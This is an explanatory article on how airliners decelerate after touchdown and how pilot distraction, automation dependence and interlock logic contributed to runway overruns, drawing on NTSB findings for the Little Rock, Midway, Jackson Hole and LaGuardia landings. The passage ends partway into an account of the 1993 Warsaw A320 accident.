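# Pilot distraction and dependence on automation while an aircraft slows and stops after landing

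## How does an airliner stop after landing, and what do the pilots do?

The landing roll is the part of a landing from touchdown until the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. A mid-sized airliner often touches down at around 140 knots (260 km/h) and loses nearly all of that speed in roughly half a minute. Three kinds of device slow it: panels on the wings called speedbrakes or ground spoilers, brakes on the main wheels, and thrust reversers on the engines. On many airliners the speedbrakes and wheel brakes work automatically after touchdown, provided the pilots have set them beforehand, while a pilot selects reverse thrust by hand. One pilot controls the aircraft. The other checks that each device has worked and calls out what it is doing. If a device fails and neither pilot notices, the aircraft may run off the far end of the runway, an event called a runway overrun. (A runway excursion is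 the wider term, and includes leaving the runway at the side.)

The reliability of the automatic devices is a great advantage, but it also means that pilots have to watch for a fault most of them hardly ever see. They have to do this while other things compete for their attention, and they have only seconds to notice the fault in time to help.

### What each device contributes

Wheel brakes do most of the stopping on a dry runway, but the tyres' grip limits how hard they can slow the aircraft. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Braking Devices*, a briefing note for airline pilots, braking force equals the load on the wheel multiplied by the friction coefficient of the runway. An anti-skid system releases and reapplies brake pressure to keep each wheel turning about 10 percent slower than it would roll freely, which is where friction peaks. This makes the best use of the available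 grip but cannot increase it.

At touchdown, the wings still carry almost all of the aircraft's weight, so the wheel brakes can do little to slow it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the main wheels carry 60 percent of the weight once the nosewheel is down, because the wing then meets the air at a flatter angle, and 85 percent once the speedbrakes are up. These raised panels reduce lift and increase aerodynamic drag by 130 percent, but the added weight on the wheels does more to slow the aircraft.

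American Airlines warned pilots in its Boeing 757 and 767 operating manual that without speedbrakes, braking effectiveness may fall at first by as much as 60 percent. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites the figure in *Runway Overrun, American Airlines Flight 2253* (2012), its report on a 757 that overran the runway at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in 2010. The Foundation's figures imply a smaller loss. If the share of the aircraft's weight on the wheels fell from 85 percent to 60 percent, braking force would drop by about 30 percent, and by more if the nose were still up.

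Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forward. On the Boeing 737, sleeves on the engine slide aft and doors block the fan air, deflecting it forward. The force does not depend on the runway surface and is greatest at high speed, so reversers help most early in the landing roll and on slippery runways. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular (AC) *91-79B* (2023) gives multipliers for converting a jet's flight-test landing distance on a dry runway into a realistic one. On a dry runway the multiplier is 1.67 with or without reverse thrust. Where braking action is poor, it is 3.4 with reverse thrust and 5.1 without.

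Even so, reverse thrust provides only about 20 percent of the total braking force available on a slippery runway, according to *Landing on Contaminated Runways*, a page in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary. SKYbrary's guidance for crews, *Thrust Reversers*, says that prompt reversers nearly always help considerably less than prompt speedbrakes, and advises pilots to make sure of the speedbrakes first.

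### How the aircraft registers that it has landed

Fully raising the speedbrakes or putting the engines in reverse could be disastrous in flight. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after a thrust reverser deployed by itself during the climb. Manufacturers therefore use air/ground logic, a set of sensors and rules for combining their signals, to keep the stopping devices locked out until the aircraft is on the runway.

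The rules differ between aircraft types. On the 757, the wheel assemblies of the two main landing gear legs hang tilted in flight, with the rear wheels about 9.6 degrees low. Touchdown pushes them level. When four proximity sensors, two on each leg, all register a tilt below about 5.4 degrees, the signal changes from "air" to "ground". If any one of the four registers a leg unloading, as in a small bounce, the signal returns to "air". The NTSB looked at the previous 13 landings of the Jackson Hole aircraft and found a similar flicker in the signal in two of them.

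Eight of the 737's twelve spoiler panels rise once the throttles are at idle and the main wheels have spun up to 60 knots, according to the FAA's *Southwest Airlines Flight 1248, N471WN*, an account of a 2005 overrun in Chicago. Compression of the right main landing gear strut opens a valve for the other four. If the system detects no wheel spin-up, compression of either main strut can substitute for it. Embraer's *Proper Use of Deceleration Devices* (2014), presented at a safety seminar, describes a different arrangement. The manufacturer's ground spoilers open when the thrust levers are at idle, the airspeed is above 60 knots and three of four weight sensors indicate "ground". Two sensors on the same side are enough if the wheels are turning faster than 45 knots. The system holds the "ground" signal for five seconds after the sensors revert to "air", in case the aircraft bounces.

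### A normal landing roll

Airlines divide the work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring, and the captain or first officer may take either role. The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". The FAA argued in *AC 120-71A* (2003) that the old term "misses the point", since crew studies and accident data showed how vital that pilot was as a monitor. Its successor, *AC 120-71B* (2017), gives the pilot monitoring three duties: watch the state of the aircraft and its systems, call out deviations, and intervene if necessary.

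During the approach, the pilots prepare the stopping devices by moving the speedbrake lever to its "armed" position and choosing an autobrake setting. The autobrake applies the wheel brakes after touchdown without anyone touching the pedals. On the 737, its landing settings are 1, 2, 3 and MAX.

What follows uses American's 757 procedures, as the NTSB recorded them, with other types where they differ.

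**From touchdown to about two seconds after.** The main wheels meet the runway and the air/ground signal changes to "ground". An actuator drives the speedbrake lever aft, and the panels rise with it. The lever is on the centre console, where both pilots can see and reach it, and its aft position is the only positive sign on the 757 that the speedbrakes are out. The pilot monitoring checks the lever and makes a callout, which is a set phrase announcing the state of a device. The callout is "deployed" if the lever has moved aft and "no spoilers" if it has not. If it has not, the captain pulls it by hand, whether flying or monitoring.

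Meanwhile, over the next few seconds, the pilot flying lifts the reverse thrust levers as far as a mechanical stop, the interlock. Amber lights show the reversers in transit and green ones show them fully deployed. The interlock releases when the reversers reach mid-travel, and the pilot then pulls the levers further back to add power. If either engine's green light does not come on, the pilot monitoring calls "no reverse" and names the engine. American's manual set no callout for successful deployment, so silence could mean that both reversers had opened or that nobody had looked. The Airbus A320 procedure reproduced by EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires the crew to check for a green "REV" indication and announce it.

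Wheel braking begins in the same few seconds. Embraer's autobrake engages only after two seconds of continuous "ground" signal. On many aircraft, low autobrake settings add a delay so that the reversers can slow the aircraft while its speed is high.

Between 80 and 60 knots, about 10 to 14 seconds after touchdown at a medium rate of slowing, the pilot flying returns the reversers to idle, and the wheel brakes make up for the lost reverse thrust. The autobrake can bring the aircraft to a complete stop, but the pilot flying normally takes over by pressing the pedals. On Embraer's jets, the autobrake disengages once the pedals pass 20 percent of their travel. At that point the pedals can command less pressure than the autobrake was applying, so a pilot who presses them gently to brake harder may get less braking.

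### Why the feel of braking can mislead

An autobrake setting fixes a rate of deceleration and leaves the brake pressure to vary. Embraer's three settings correspond to 0.12, 0.25 and 0.40 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The system compares the actual deceleration with the target and makes up whatever the other forces do not supply:

wheel braking = target deceleration − (air drag + reverse thrust)

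The FAA notes that brake pressure on the 737 falls as the reversers and spoilers take effect. At a low autobrake setting, the brakes may do nothing at first.

If the reversers stay shut on a long dry runway, the autobrake raises the brake pressure so that the aircraft still slows at the selected rate, and the pilots feel the deceleration they expected. A low autobrake setting could hide a failure of the speedbrakes to deploy in the same way, as long as the lightly loaded tyres still had enough grip. On a slippery runway, the tyres run out of grip and the deceleration falls below the target. The pilots then feel that something is wrong, but the sensation is much the same whether the cause is ice, undeployed speedbrakes or a brake fault.

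Pilots can mistake a slippery runway for a brake failure, as in an event described in Airbus' *Is it a Loss of Braking?*. An A321 landing in heavy rain reached a stretch of runway where friction fell abruptly from good to poor, and the autobrake's "DECEL" light went out. That light means only that deceleration exceeds 80 percent of the target, but the pilot monitoring announced that the autobrake was lost. The pilot flying pressed the pedals fully and felt no improvement, and five seconds later the crew switched off the anti-skid. All four main wheels locked and the aircraft slid off the runway. The flight data showed that the autobrake had activated correctly, and the anti-skid had been working until the crew turned it off.

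Airbus therefore bases its standard "DECEL" callout on the deceleration the pilot monitoring feels, confirmed by the speed trend on the main flight display, rather than on the light. The callout is a reliable check on whether the aircraft is slowing, but it cannot replace a look at the speedbrakes because it reflects only the combined effect of all the forces on the aircraft.

### The arithmetic of stopping

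If an aircraft slows at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v*, it stops after a time *v/a*. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so the distance it covers is

distance = *v*² / (2*a*)

At 140 knots (72 m/s) and 3 m/s², that comes to about 860 m in 24 seconds. The rates typical of different kinds of braking, from the Flight Safety Foundation, give very different results from the same touchdown speed:

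| Braking | Speed lost per second | Deceleration | Distance from 140 knots | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobrake, low | 3 knots | 1.5 m/s² | about 1,680 m | 47 s |
| Autobrake, medium | 6 knots | 3.1 m/s² | about 840 m | 23 s |
| Maximum pedal braking | 8 to 10 knots | 4.1 to 5.1 m/s² | about 630 to 500 m | 18 to 14 s |

These rates require enough grip between the tires and the runway. The FAA's *AC 25-32* (2015), which advises manufacturers on landing-distance data, sets the wheel braking coefficient at 0.16 for a runway with medium braking action and 0.08 for ice. With the aircraft's whole weight on braked wheels, the brakes could therefore provide at most about 1.6 m/s² of deceleration on the first surface and 0.8 m/s² on ice (the coefficient multiplied by 9.8 m/s²). On either surface, the brakes alone cannot reach the rate set by medium autobrake.

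Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the early seconds matter most. In the 860 m example, the aircraft covers half the distance in the first seven seconds, and is still doing about 100 knots at the end of them. The remaining half takes 17 seconds. Each second of delay before slowing begins adds about 72 m. A similar FAA rule for pilots adds 200 feet (61 m) for every second beyond two that they take to deploy the deceleration devices, based on a speed of 118 knots.

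Usually the aircraft still slows a little while a device is not working, so each second of delay adds less to the stopping distance. If it slows at 2 m/s² instead of 3 m/s² for the first ten seconds, until somebody notices and corrects the fault, it needs about 1,070 m to stop, some 210 m more than planned.

The FAA recommends that crews add a safety margin of at least 15 percent to the landing distance they calculate before arrival. That distance includes the stretch flown over the runway before touchdown, for which the FAA normally allows seven seconds, or a little over 500 m at this speed. Fifteen percent of the total is again about 210 m. Ten seconds at two-thirds of the expected deceleration would therefore use up the whole margin, as would three seconds with no slowing. FAA guidance allows at least one second for each action a pilot takes to deploy a device, but lets manufacturers use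 the demonstrated operating time for automatic devices, with no added delay. The ordinary figure for a landing with automatic speedbrakes thus includes no time for a pilot to notice that they have not deployed.

### Four ways of not noticing

Several things can keep a pilot from noticing that a lever has not moved, and accident reports and everyday speech often do not distinguish between them.

Distraction occurs when another event or task draws a pilot's attention away from a needed task. The distracting task may itself be part of the job. A pilot monitoring who turns to help with a stuck reverser is distracted from the speedbrakes, and so is one who answers an ill-timed radio call.

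Attention narrowing means fixating on one problem and missing other visible cues. Pilots also call this tunnelling, and the FAA lists "channelized attention" among the signs of diminished performance that crews should learn to recognise. Unlike a distraction, which can be over in a second, attention narrowing keeps the pilot fixated on the problem even when the speedbrake lever is in plain view and the end of the runway is approaching.

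Automation complacency means watching a system less closely than its possible failures warrant because it has been reliable. It can occur without any interruption. On a quiet flight deck, a pilot may be complacent if they call "deployed" as soon as the lever starts to move, having seen it travel all the way on every previous landing. Nobody can watch everything all the time, so calling a pilot complacent requires a judgement about how much watching would have been enough.

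Automation dependence goes further. It is reliance on automation to the point that it weakens a pilot's monitoring or ability to take over. It can exist without complacency. A pilot might watch the speedbrake lever, see that it hasn't moved, and then lose four seconds because pulling it by hand has become unfamiliar. The reverse also happens, when a pilot who could deploy the speedbrakes instantly never looks at the lever.

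All four can end with the speedbrakes down and nobody aware of it, so the outcome alone does not show which one was the cause. In the Jackson Hole case, the NTSB named distraction in its formal finding of cause but was less certain about the captain's expectation of reliable systems, writing only that it "might have led to less vigilant monitoring".

### What investigators have to work with

The flight data recorder stores lever positions, the air/ground signal and the aircraft's speed, often several times a second, which shows when each device moved. The cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' callouts and their tone of voice, which is sometimes useful. Comparing the two recordings can show that a pilot called "deployed" while the speedbrakes were still down. Manufacturers can then calculate where the aircraft would have stopped if a particular device had worked.

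Recorders can also be faulty. At Jackson Hole, the vertical acceleration channel, which investigators normally use to determine the moment of touchdown, was not working, so the NTSB had to use the air/ground signal instead.

Neither recording shows where a pilot was looking. Investigators rely on interviews for that and for what the pilots knew and expected. In these interviews, people reconstruct a few busy seconds when they already know the outcome.

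## What happened in the landings where pilots were distracted while stopping?

Five US landings between 1999 and 2015 are the main evidence on distraction during the landing roll. In each, experienced pilots lost track of one stopping device while they dealt with something else. Two of the landings killed people. The NTSB investigated all five and reported runway measurements in feet (1,000 feet is about 305 m).

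### Jackson Hole, 2010: the speedbrakes nobody checked

American Airlines flight 2253, a Boeing 757 with 185 people aboard, landed at Jackson Hole in light snow on 29 December 2010. The runway is 6,300 feet long and slopes slightly downhill. An hour earlier the pilot of a smaller jet had reported good braking on the first two-thirds and poor braking on the last third.

The first officer was flying and the captain was monitoring. The captain had almost 10,800 hours on the 757 and estimated that he had flown into Jackson Hole 300 to 400 times. The pilots planned to touch down early, brake hard and stop before the slippery part of the runway. They armed the speedbrakes and set the autobrake to MAX. On the cockpit voice recording, they discussed using the wheel brakes and reversers to slow down, but not the speedbrakes.

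The aircraft touched down firmly about 600 feet along the runway. Within about a second, the speedbrakes and the reversers had both failed for unrelated reasons.

The speedbrake fault was in the clutch that connects an actuator to the speedbrake lever. The clutch's manufacturer had not properly secured one of the four pins inside, and the clutch occasionally failed to transmit the actuator's force. At Jackson Hole, the lever began to move, returned to "armed" when the air/ground signal switched to "air" for half a second, and stayed there when the signal returned to "ground". Either pilot could still have pulled the lever by hand.

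The reversers had no defect. The first officer lifted the levers at once, as planned, but the signal flickered just after the reversers began to open, and that timing made them lock partway. To free them, a pilot had to push the levers back to the stowed position and wait about five seconds before trying again. Neither pilot knew this, and the NTSB found that American's other 757 pilots and the manager of the fleet didn't know it either.

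| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| about 1 | Speedbrake lever moves briefly and returns to "armed"; reversers start to open and lock |
| 2.8 | Captain calls "deployed", with the speedbrakes still down |
| 4.0 | Captain calls "two in reverse", with the reversers locked partway |
| 4.5 | First officer says "no reverse" in a strained voice |
| 5.3 | Captain starts to take over the reverse levers |
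| 7.6 | Captain tells the first officer to steer |
| about 10 | One pilot, probably the captain, briefly stows the levers and pulls them back |
| 16 | Captain says he has maximum braking |
| about 18 | Reversers open, with about 2,100 feet of runway left |
| about 28 | Engines reach full reverse power |
| 30 | First officer radios that the aircraft is going off the end |

The 757 stopped in deep snow about 730 feet past the end of the runway, and no one was injured. Both pilots told investigators that they had not known about the speedbrakes until after the aircraft stopped. Within a minute of the aircraft leaving the runway, the first officer told the captain, "we did everything right we didn't get the thrust reversers".

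Both of the captain's callouts were wrong, probably because he made them too early. The NTSB concluded that he saw the speedbrake lever start to move and called "deployed", expecting it to keep moving. He probably called "two in reverse" when he saw the amber in-transit lights. The first officer corrected the reverser callout half a second later, but nobody corrected the speedbrake callout. The NTSB thought both pilots then probably believed the speedbrakes were working.

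At the NTSB's request, Boeing calculated where the aircraft would have stopped under three sets of conditions, all with the good braking the pilots had expected:

| Reversers | Speedbrakes | Stopping point | Relative to the runway end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt | about 3,800 feet | 2,500 feet to spare |
| Late | Prompt | about 4,500 feet | 1,800 feet to spare |
| Late | Never deployed | about 6,800 feet | 500 feet beyond |

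The late reversers added about 700 feet to the stopping distance. The missing speedbrakes added another 2,300 feet and turned a comfortable stop into an overrun. The pilots spent the whole landing roll on the reversers, the less important failure. If they had given up on them and pulled the speedbrake lever, they would almost certainly have stayed on the runway.

The calculations have some limits. Boeing's program could not model the engines' gradual build-up of power, so it assumed full reverse thrust from 21.8 seconds. Boeing also reported no case with prompt reversers and no speedbrakes, so the figures do not show whether working reversers could have made up for the captain's mistake. "Prompt" speedbrakes are ones that rise automatically at touchdown, whereas a pilot needs time to notice and act. But an aircraft doing 140 knots covers about 236 feet each second, so 1,800 feet would have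 allowed more than seven seconds, even with no slowing.

A later landing suggests that a crew could catch the fault. On 31 March 2011, the speedbrakes of the same aircraft again failed to deploy. That crew noticed, pulled the lever and stopped on the runway. Investigators took the mechanism apart only after this second failure, and found the loose pin.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the defective clutch and the captain's failure to monitor the speedbrakes and extend them by hand. It also named the reversers' failure to open as causal, and listed the captain's unconfirmed callout and his distraction by the reversers as contributing factors. The captain began taking over the reverse levers less than a second after hearing "no reverse", and from then on neither pilot was monitoring. The board thought he would most likely have seen the speedbrake lever if he had kept monitoring and left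 the reverse levers to the first officer.

The board's vice chairman, Christopher Hart, thought this criticism partly reflected hindsight. In a statement attached to the report, he argued that it was reasonable for the captain to help, and that investigators might have blamed him for not helping if the levers had only needed a harder pull. Another member, Robert Sumwalt, complained that the report explained the false callouts but not why both pilots fixated on the reversers. He suggested that they knew how demanding the landing was and were then surprised when the reversers stuck. All four members who took part in the decision endorsed both statements.

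### Midway, 2005: the first use of the autobrake

Southwest Airlines flight 1248, a Boeing 737 with 103 people aboard, landed in snow at Chicago Midway on 8 December 2005. The speedbrakes worked, but the pilots neglected the thrust reversers. The runway had 5,826 feet available for landing. According to the NTSB's accident report, the aircraft touched down about 1,250 feet along it at a ground speed of 131 knots, with a tailwind of 8 to 9 knots.

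Within about 1.2 seconds the speedbrakes were fully out and the autobrake, set to MAX, was applying the brakes. Neither pilot had ever landed with an autobrake, even in a simulator. Southwest had only just finished equipping its fleet with autobrakes, and pilots had prepared through a self-study course. A bulletin issued that day put off the start of the new procedure for another four days, but both pilots had missed it.

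The captain, who was flying, had difficulty moving the levers when he tried to select reverse thrust. He felt the anti-skid system cycling, then felt it stop, and the aircraft seemed to speed up. He pressed the brake pedals and did not go back to the reversers. The first officer also felt the deceleration decrease. He called "brakes, brakes, brakes" and pressed his own pedals, then looked at the console and saw that the reverse levers were still stowed. He moved the captain's hand away and selected maximum reverse about 15 seconds after touchdown.

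The reversers were fully open 18 seconds after touchdown, but the engines took another nine seconds to build up power. By then the aircraft had slowed to 62 knots. It left the pavement at 53 knots, broke through the airport fence and hit a car on the road outside, killing a child. Four Southwest 737s had landed on the same runway in the previous 21 minutes, all with their reversers fully open within four seconds of touchdown.

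The captain told investigators that the autobrake had distracted him after his first attempt to use the reversers. Southwest's manual called for crews on slippery runways to apply manual brakes and reversers together, and the autobrake removed the manual braking they were used to. The NTSB found that a trial period beforehand would have let pilots get used to the changed sequence. The autobrake distracted the captain because it was new to him. Automation complacency does not describe this case well, since the pilots had no experience with the autobrake that could have led them to trust it.

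The NTSB ruled out mechanical or physical difficulty with the levers as the reason for the delay. Investigators found nothing wrong with the mechanism, and the last ten crews to fly the aircraft had reported no trouble with it. Several Southwest pilots said the levers could catch if they pulled them too quickly past the interlock, but that they moved freely on a second try. The captain's levers may well have caught for a moment, but that would not explain why he never tried them again.

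NTSB simulations show what different uses of reverse thrust would have done on the same runway in the same weather:

| Reverse thrust | Stopping point relative to the runway end |
|---|---|
| As flown: maximum, but late | 753 feet beyond |
| Southwest's routine: prompt, reduced from 80 knots | 1,351 feet beyond |
| Boeing's procedure: prompt, reduced from 60 knots | 531 feet beyond |
| Maximum from 2 seconds, held until the aircraft stops | 271 feet before |

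(The aircraft actually stopped about 500 feet beyond the end, because it hit several obstacles.)

The NTSB formally found that the aircraft would have stayed on the runway if the pilots had promptly applied maximum reverse thrust and held it until the aircraft stopped. If they had instead followed Southwest's routine on time, the aircraft would have needed almost 600 feet more to stop than it did with the late reversers, because the routine called for reducing reverse thrust just when this crew was using all of it. Compared with the best case, using the reversers late added 1,024 feet to the stopping distance.

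The tailwind added even more to the stopping distance. With an equal headwind and the same late reversers, the aircraft would have stopped 584 feet before the end of the runway, a difference of more than 1,300 feet. The pilots had used a laptop program to check that they could stop, and it calculated a margin of 40 feet for poor braking. But the program capped the tailwind at 5 knots, the airline's limit for such conditions. With the reported 8 knots, it would have calculated a 260-foot overrun.

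The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilots' failure to use reverse thrust in time because the unfamiliar autobrake distracted them. The contributing factors it listed included the computer's design, unclear guidance from Southwest, the lack of a trial period and the pilots' decision not to divert. The distraction mattered so much because the landing already had almost no margin. The NTSB noted that a delay in selecting reverse would have added less distance on a dry or merely wet runway.

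### Midway, 2011: the speedbrakes nobody armed

Southwest flight 1919, another 737, landed at Midway in rain on 26 April 2011. This time the trouble began well before touchdown, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. The pilots had prepared for the wrong one of two approach procedures with similar names, and when they discovered this, they had to reprogram the flight computer on the way down. Southwest had been using the correct type of approach for only three and a half months.

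More interruptions followed, beginning when the first officer had to wait because the aircraft was flying too fast for the next flap setting. The pilots also asked the tower about a rain shower, and the first officer found that he had set an altitude reminder wrongly. The wait for the flaps came when the crew would normally have run the Before Landing checklist, which includes arming the speedbrakes. Neither pilot mentions the checklist on the voice recording, and the speedbrake lever stayed in its down position.

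The aircraft touched down less than 500 feet along the available runway at a ground speed of 143 knots. The autobrake came on, but the captain sensed weak braking and was pressing the pedals hard within about a second. Brake pressure rose to its maximum and stayed there. Eight seconds after touchdown he said "I got no brakes", and the first officer answered that he was braking too.

The brakes were working properly, but without the speedbrakes there was too little weight on the tyres for the brakes to be fully effective. The pilots felt the reduced braking and mistook it for a brake problem, which kept their attention on the pedals and away from the speedbrake lever.

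About 16 seconds after touchdown, with only about 1,500 feet of runway left, one of the pilots moved the reverse levers. On the 737 this also raises the speedbrakes, even if the pilots have not armed them, so the crew did not need to notice the omission to correct it. The aircraft ran off the pavement near the end of the runway at about 30 knots. It stopped in soft grass, and none of the 139 people aboard was hurt.

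Boeing's simulations gave similar results to those for Jackson Hole. If the speedbrakes had deployed at touchdown, the 737 would have stopped about 900 feet before the end of the runway, even without reverse thrust. With reverse thrust as well, it would have had almost 1,950 feet to spare. Since the reverse levers also raise the speedbrakes, selecting reverse at the usual time would probably have stopped the aircraft on the runway even though nobody had armed the speedbrakes.

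According to the NTSB, workload and interruptions during the approach led the pilots to omit the checklist, and the apparent brake failure then probably distracted them from monitoring the aircraft's configuration on the runway. The board listed both as contributing factors and identified the delay in deploying the speedbrakes and reversers as the probable cause.

The NTSB appears to have confused the two Midway landings at one point in its Jackson Hole report. While arguing for a cockpit warning, it wrote that the monitoring pilot on flight 1248 had also failed to notice that the speedbrakes hadn't deployed. But that flight's data recorder shows they were fully deployed within about 1.2 seconds, and the FAA also says they worked normally. The description fits flight 1919, which the NTSB was still investigating at the time. The report describes both landings correctly two pages earlier.

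### Little Rock, 1999: a skid that hid its own cause

American Airlines flight 1420 had also landed with unarmed speedbrakes. The MD-82 reached Little Rock in a thunderstorm just before midnight on 1 June 1999 and ran off the end of the runway at 97 knots. It crashed into a structure supporting approach lights, killing the captain and ten passengers.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2001), a letter to the FAA summarising much of the investigation, describes a rushed approach and an unfinished Before Landing checklist. American's manual did not specify which pilot should arm the speedbrakes. Instructors taught that the non-flying pilot should arm them, but on ordinary flights captains usually did it themselves because the lever is on their side of the console. The first officer, who was not flying, later said he thought the captain had armed them.

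Sound from the voice recorder helped to show that nobody had armed the speedbrake lever. At touchdown, the recorder picked up a 0.08-second squeak from the speedbrake actuator. In tests with the lever armed, the squeak lasted at least twice as long, while in a test with the lever unarmed, it was similarly short. The actuator had worked, but the lever was not in position for it to push.

The aircraft touched down at 160 knots, about 2,000 feet along a 7,200-foot runway, already sliding to the right in a crosswind of 20 to 25 knots. Four seconds later the first officer said, "we're sliding". The captain began braking after about five seconds and reached full pressure only after about eleven, probably because he was using the same pedals to steer with the rudder. He also used far more reverse thrust than the manual allowed on a slippery runway, which on this type of aircraft disturbs the airflow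 over the rudder and makes steering even harder.

The NTSB calculated that an MD-80 of similar weight at 140 knots has about 65 percent of its weight on the main wheels with the speedbrakes up, but only about 15 percent with them down. At the same friction, that would cut the braking force by more than three-quarters. Having less weight on the wheels also weakens the tyres' sideways grip, which pilots need to keep straight in a crosswind. The lack of speedbrakes therefore helped cause the skid, and controlling the skid may have kept the pilots from noticing that the speedbrakes were down.

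The NTSB itself used the word "may." American required both pilots to watch for the speedbrakes but had no written callout for a failure, so the pilots might have missed the failure in calmer conditions too. The NTSB was more certain about the physical effect, concluding that the lack of speedbrakes led directly to the problems with stopping and steering.

Distraction on the runway was only part of this accident. According to the NTSB, the probable causes were that the crew continued the approach after severe thunderstorms moved into the airport area and did not make sure that the speedbrakes had extended. Fatigue, stress, the excessive crosswind and the high reverse thrust contributed.

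### LaGuardia, 2015: too much reverse thrust

On 5 March 2015, Delta Air Lines flight 1086 landed in snow at New York's LaGuardia Airport and slid off the left side of the runway, even though the crew had checked the speedbrakes and called them correctly. The aircraft, an MD-88 closely related to the Little Rock aircraft, came to rest with its nose on an embankment above Flushing Bay. Twenty-nine passengers had minor injuries.

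The pilots had worried about the landing for more than an hour. They calculated that they could stop on the 7,003-foot runway only if braking was good, but for a long time they couldn't get braking reports because ploughs were clearing the snow. Two crews ahead of them then reported good braking, but when the aircraft came out of the cloud, the pilots saw that the runway was white with snow.

The MD-88's cockpit displays engine power as engine pressure ratio (EPR), the pressure of the exhaust divided by the pressure of the air entering the engine. Delta's target EPR for reverse thrust was 1.6 on a dry runway, but 1.3 on a runway that was not dry because higher settings could make the rudder ineffective.

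The NTSB reconstructed the landing roll from the recorders. The speedbrakes were out within about 1.5 seconds of touchdown, and the first officer called "spoilers up" after about three. Reverse thrust passed 1.3 between three and four seconds after touchdown and peaked between six and seven seconds, at 2.07 on the left engine and 1.91 on the right, just as the aircraft began to turn left. The first officer called "out of reverse" at 7.7 seconds and repeated the instruction twice. The captain had stowed the reversers by about nine seconds, but the aircraft left the runway about five seconds later.

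At LaGuardia, the captain had been steering against the slide and checking that the speedbrakes had deployed, because the autobrake could not engage without them. The speedbrake check was appropriate, but it was one of the things that distracted the captain from reverse thrust, whereas at Jackson Hole a reverser problem had distracted the pilots from the speedbrakes. The LaGuardia first officer noticed the error and first spoke up less than two seconds after the aircraft began to turn, but it was already too late.

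The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the captain's inability to keep the aircraft straight because he had applied excessive reverse thrust. It said the contributing factors were his stress about stopping and a workload so high that he did not immediately recognise the excessive thrust.

Data from other flights make it harder to tell how much stress and distraction mattered. The NTSB examined 80 landings by two other Delta MD-88s. At least one engine passed 1.6 in 35 of them, and all 14 landings with rain or snow exceeded 1.3. None of the 80 had a bad outcome. Delta's pilots evidently often exceeded the target, with or without unusual stress. But Flight 1086 had higher peaks than any of the 80 landings, and its rise from 1.3 to 1.6 took half a second, compared with an average of about 1.25 seconds for the left engine in the sample.

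In a presentation on the accident, NTSB staff (2016) suggested that the captain may have pulled the levers as far as he usually did, or further, and then been too busy to look at the gauges. They noted that pilots mostly land on dry runways, where the target is higher, and that people under stress tend to fall back on well-practised actions.

The NTSB had thought stress was an unlikely explanation at Jackson Hole, where experienced pilots also faced a short and partly slippery runway. Those pilots were familiar with the conditions and sounded alert and comfortable. The LaGuardia pilots had voiced their worries during the flight and then found the runway looked worse than they expected. These differences reasonably support a different conclusion about LaGuardia, though investigators had to infer the pilots' state of mind in both cases.

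The table sets out the five landings in order of date.

| Landing | What drew attention | What the pilots missed | For how long | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Rock, 1999 | Keeping straight in a crosswind | Speedbrakes not armed or deployed | Whole landing roll | About 15 percent of weight on the main wheels instead of 65; off the end at 97 knots |
| Midway, 2005 | First use of the autobrake | Reversers not selected | About 15 seconds | 1,024 feet more than with prompt, sustained maximum reverse |
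| Jackson Hole, 2010 | Locked reversers | Speedbrakes not deployed | Whole landing roll | 2,300 feet more than with late reversers alone |
| Midway, 2011 | Apparent brake failure | Speedbrakes not armed; reversers not selected | About 16 seconds | Ran off near the end instead of stopping with almost 1,950 feet to spare |
| LaGuardia, 2015 | Slide to the left; speedbrake check | Reverse thrust far above target | About 5 seconds | Loss of rudder control; off the side about 14 seconds after touchdown |

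## How can the automation's own rules keep an aircraft from stopping?

Control systems check a set of conditions before they let each stopping device work. A landing can fail one of those conditions even though the pilots feel the wheels rolling, and the speedbrakes, reversers and brakes may then activate late or not at all. At Jackson Hole, a brief change in the air/ground signal locked the thrust reversers partway, although nothing in them was broken.

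The automation's own rules kept two Airbus A320s from stopping, at Warsaw in 1993 and at São Paulo in 2007. Such rules may also have played a part at Miami in September 2026, when a Boeing 767 freighter overran the runway and killed five people on the ground. The Jackson Hole pilots could have raised the speedbrakes by hand, but the Warsaw pilots could not. The São Paulo pilots saw that the speedbrakes were down but did not correct the cause.

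### What the conditions guard against

The devices that stop an aircraft on the runway can cause a crash if they deploy in flight, as a thrust reverser did on the Lauda Air 767 in 1991. Speedbrakes are also dangerous, especially if they rise on only one wing. AIN (2022), an aviation news service, reported on a Gulfstream business jet that took off in the Dominican Republic with three panels still up on its right wing. The panels had risen on both wings before departure, but only the left ones had gone back down. The crew had trouble controlling the aircraft as soon as it left the ground, and about 16 minutes later it crashed beside the runway where they were trying to land. AIN described the panels only as a possible factor, and the case does not involve air/ground logic releasing them in flight.

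Even if they rise evenly, the panels destroy lift that an aircraft a few metres above the runway still needs. Designers therefore require several signs that the aircraft has landed and that the pilots mean to stop. Scarinci, Quilici and colleagues (2019), in *Requirement Generation for Highly Integrated Aircraft Systems Through STPA*, describe the release of a thrust reverser as a "vetoing logic". Airspeed, weight on the wheels and the position of the speedbrakes can each block it, and each signal comes from a different system on the aircraft. (STPA is a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts.)

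### Warsaw, 1993: weight on one leg

Lufthansa flight 2904, an A320 with 70 people aboard, landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a storm front crossed the airport. Crews ahead had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual instructed. The tower had last reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but by touchdown the wind was behind the aircraft and adding about 18 knots to its ground speed. The cockpit instruments displayed the tailwind, but the crew did not act on it, according to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

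The aircraft was banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind. Its right main wheels touched down 770 m beyond the threshold of the 2,800 m runway, hard enough to compress the right landing gear's shock absorber. The left shock absorber did not compress for another nine seconds.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance from threshold | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main leg compresses |
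| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nosewheel is down |
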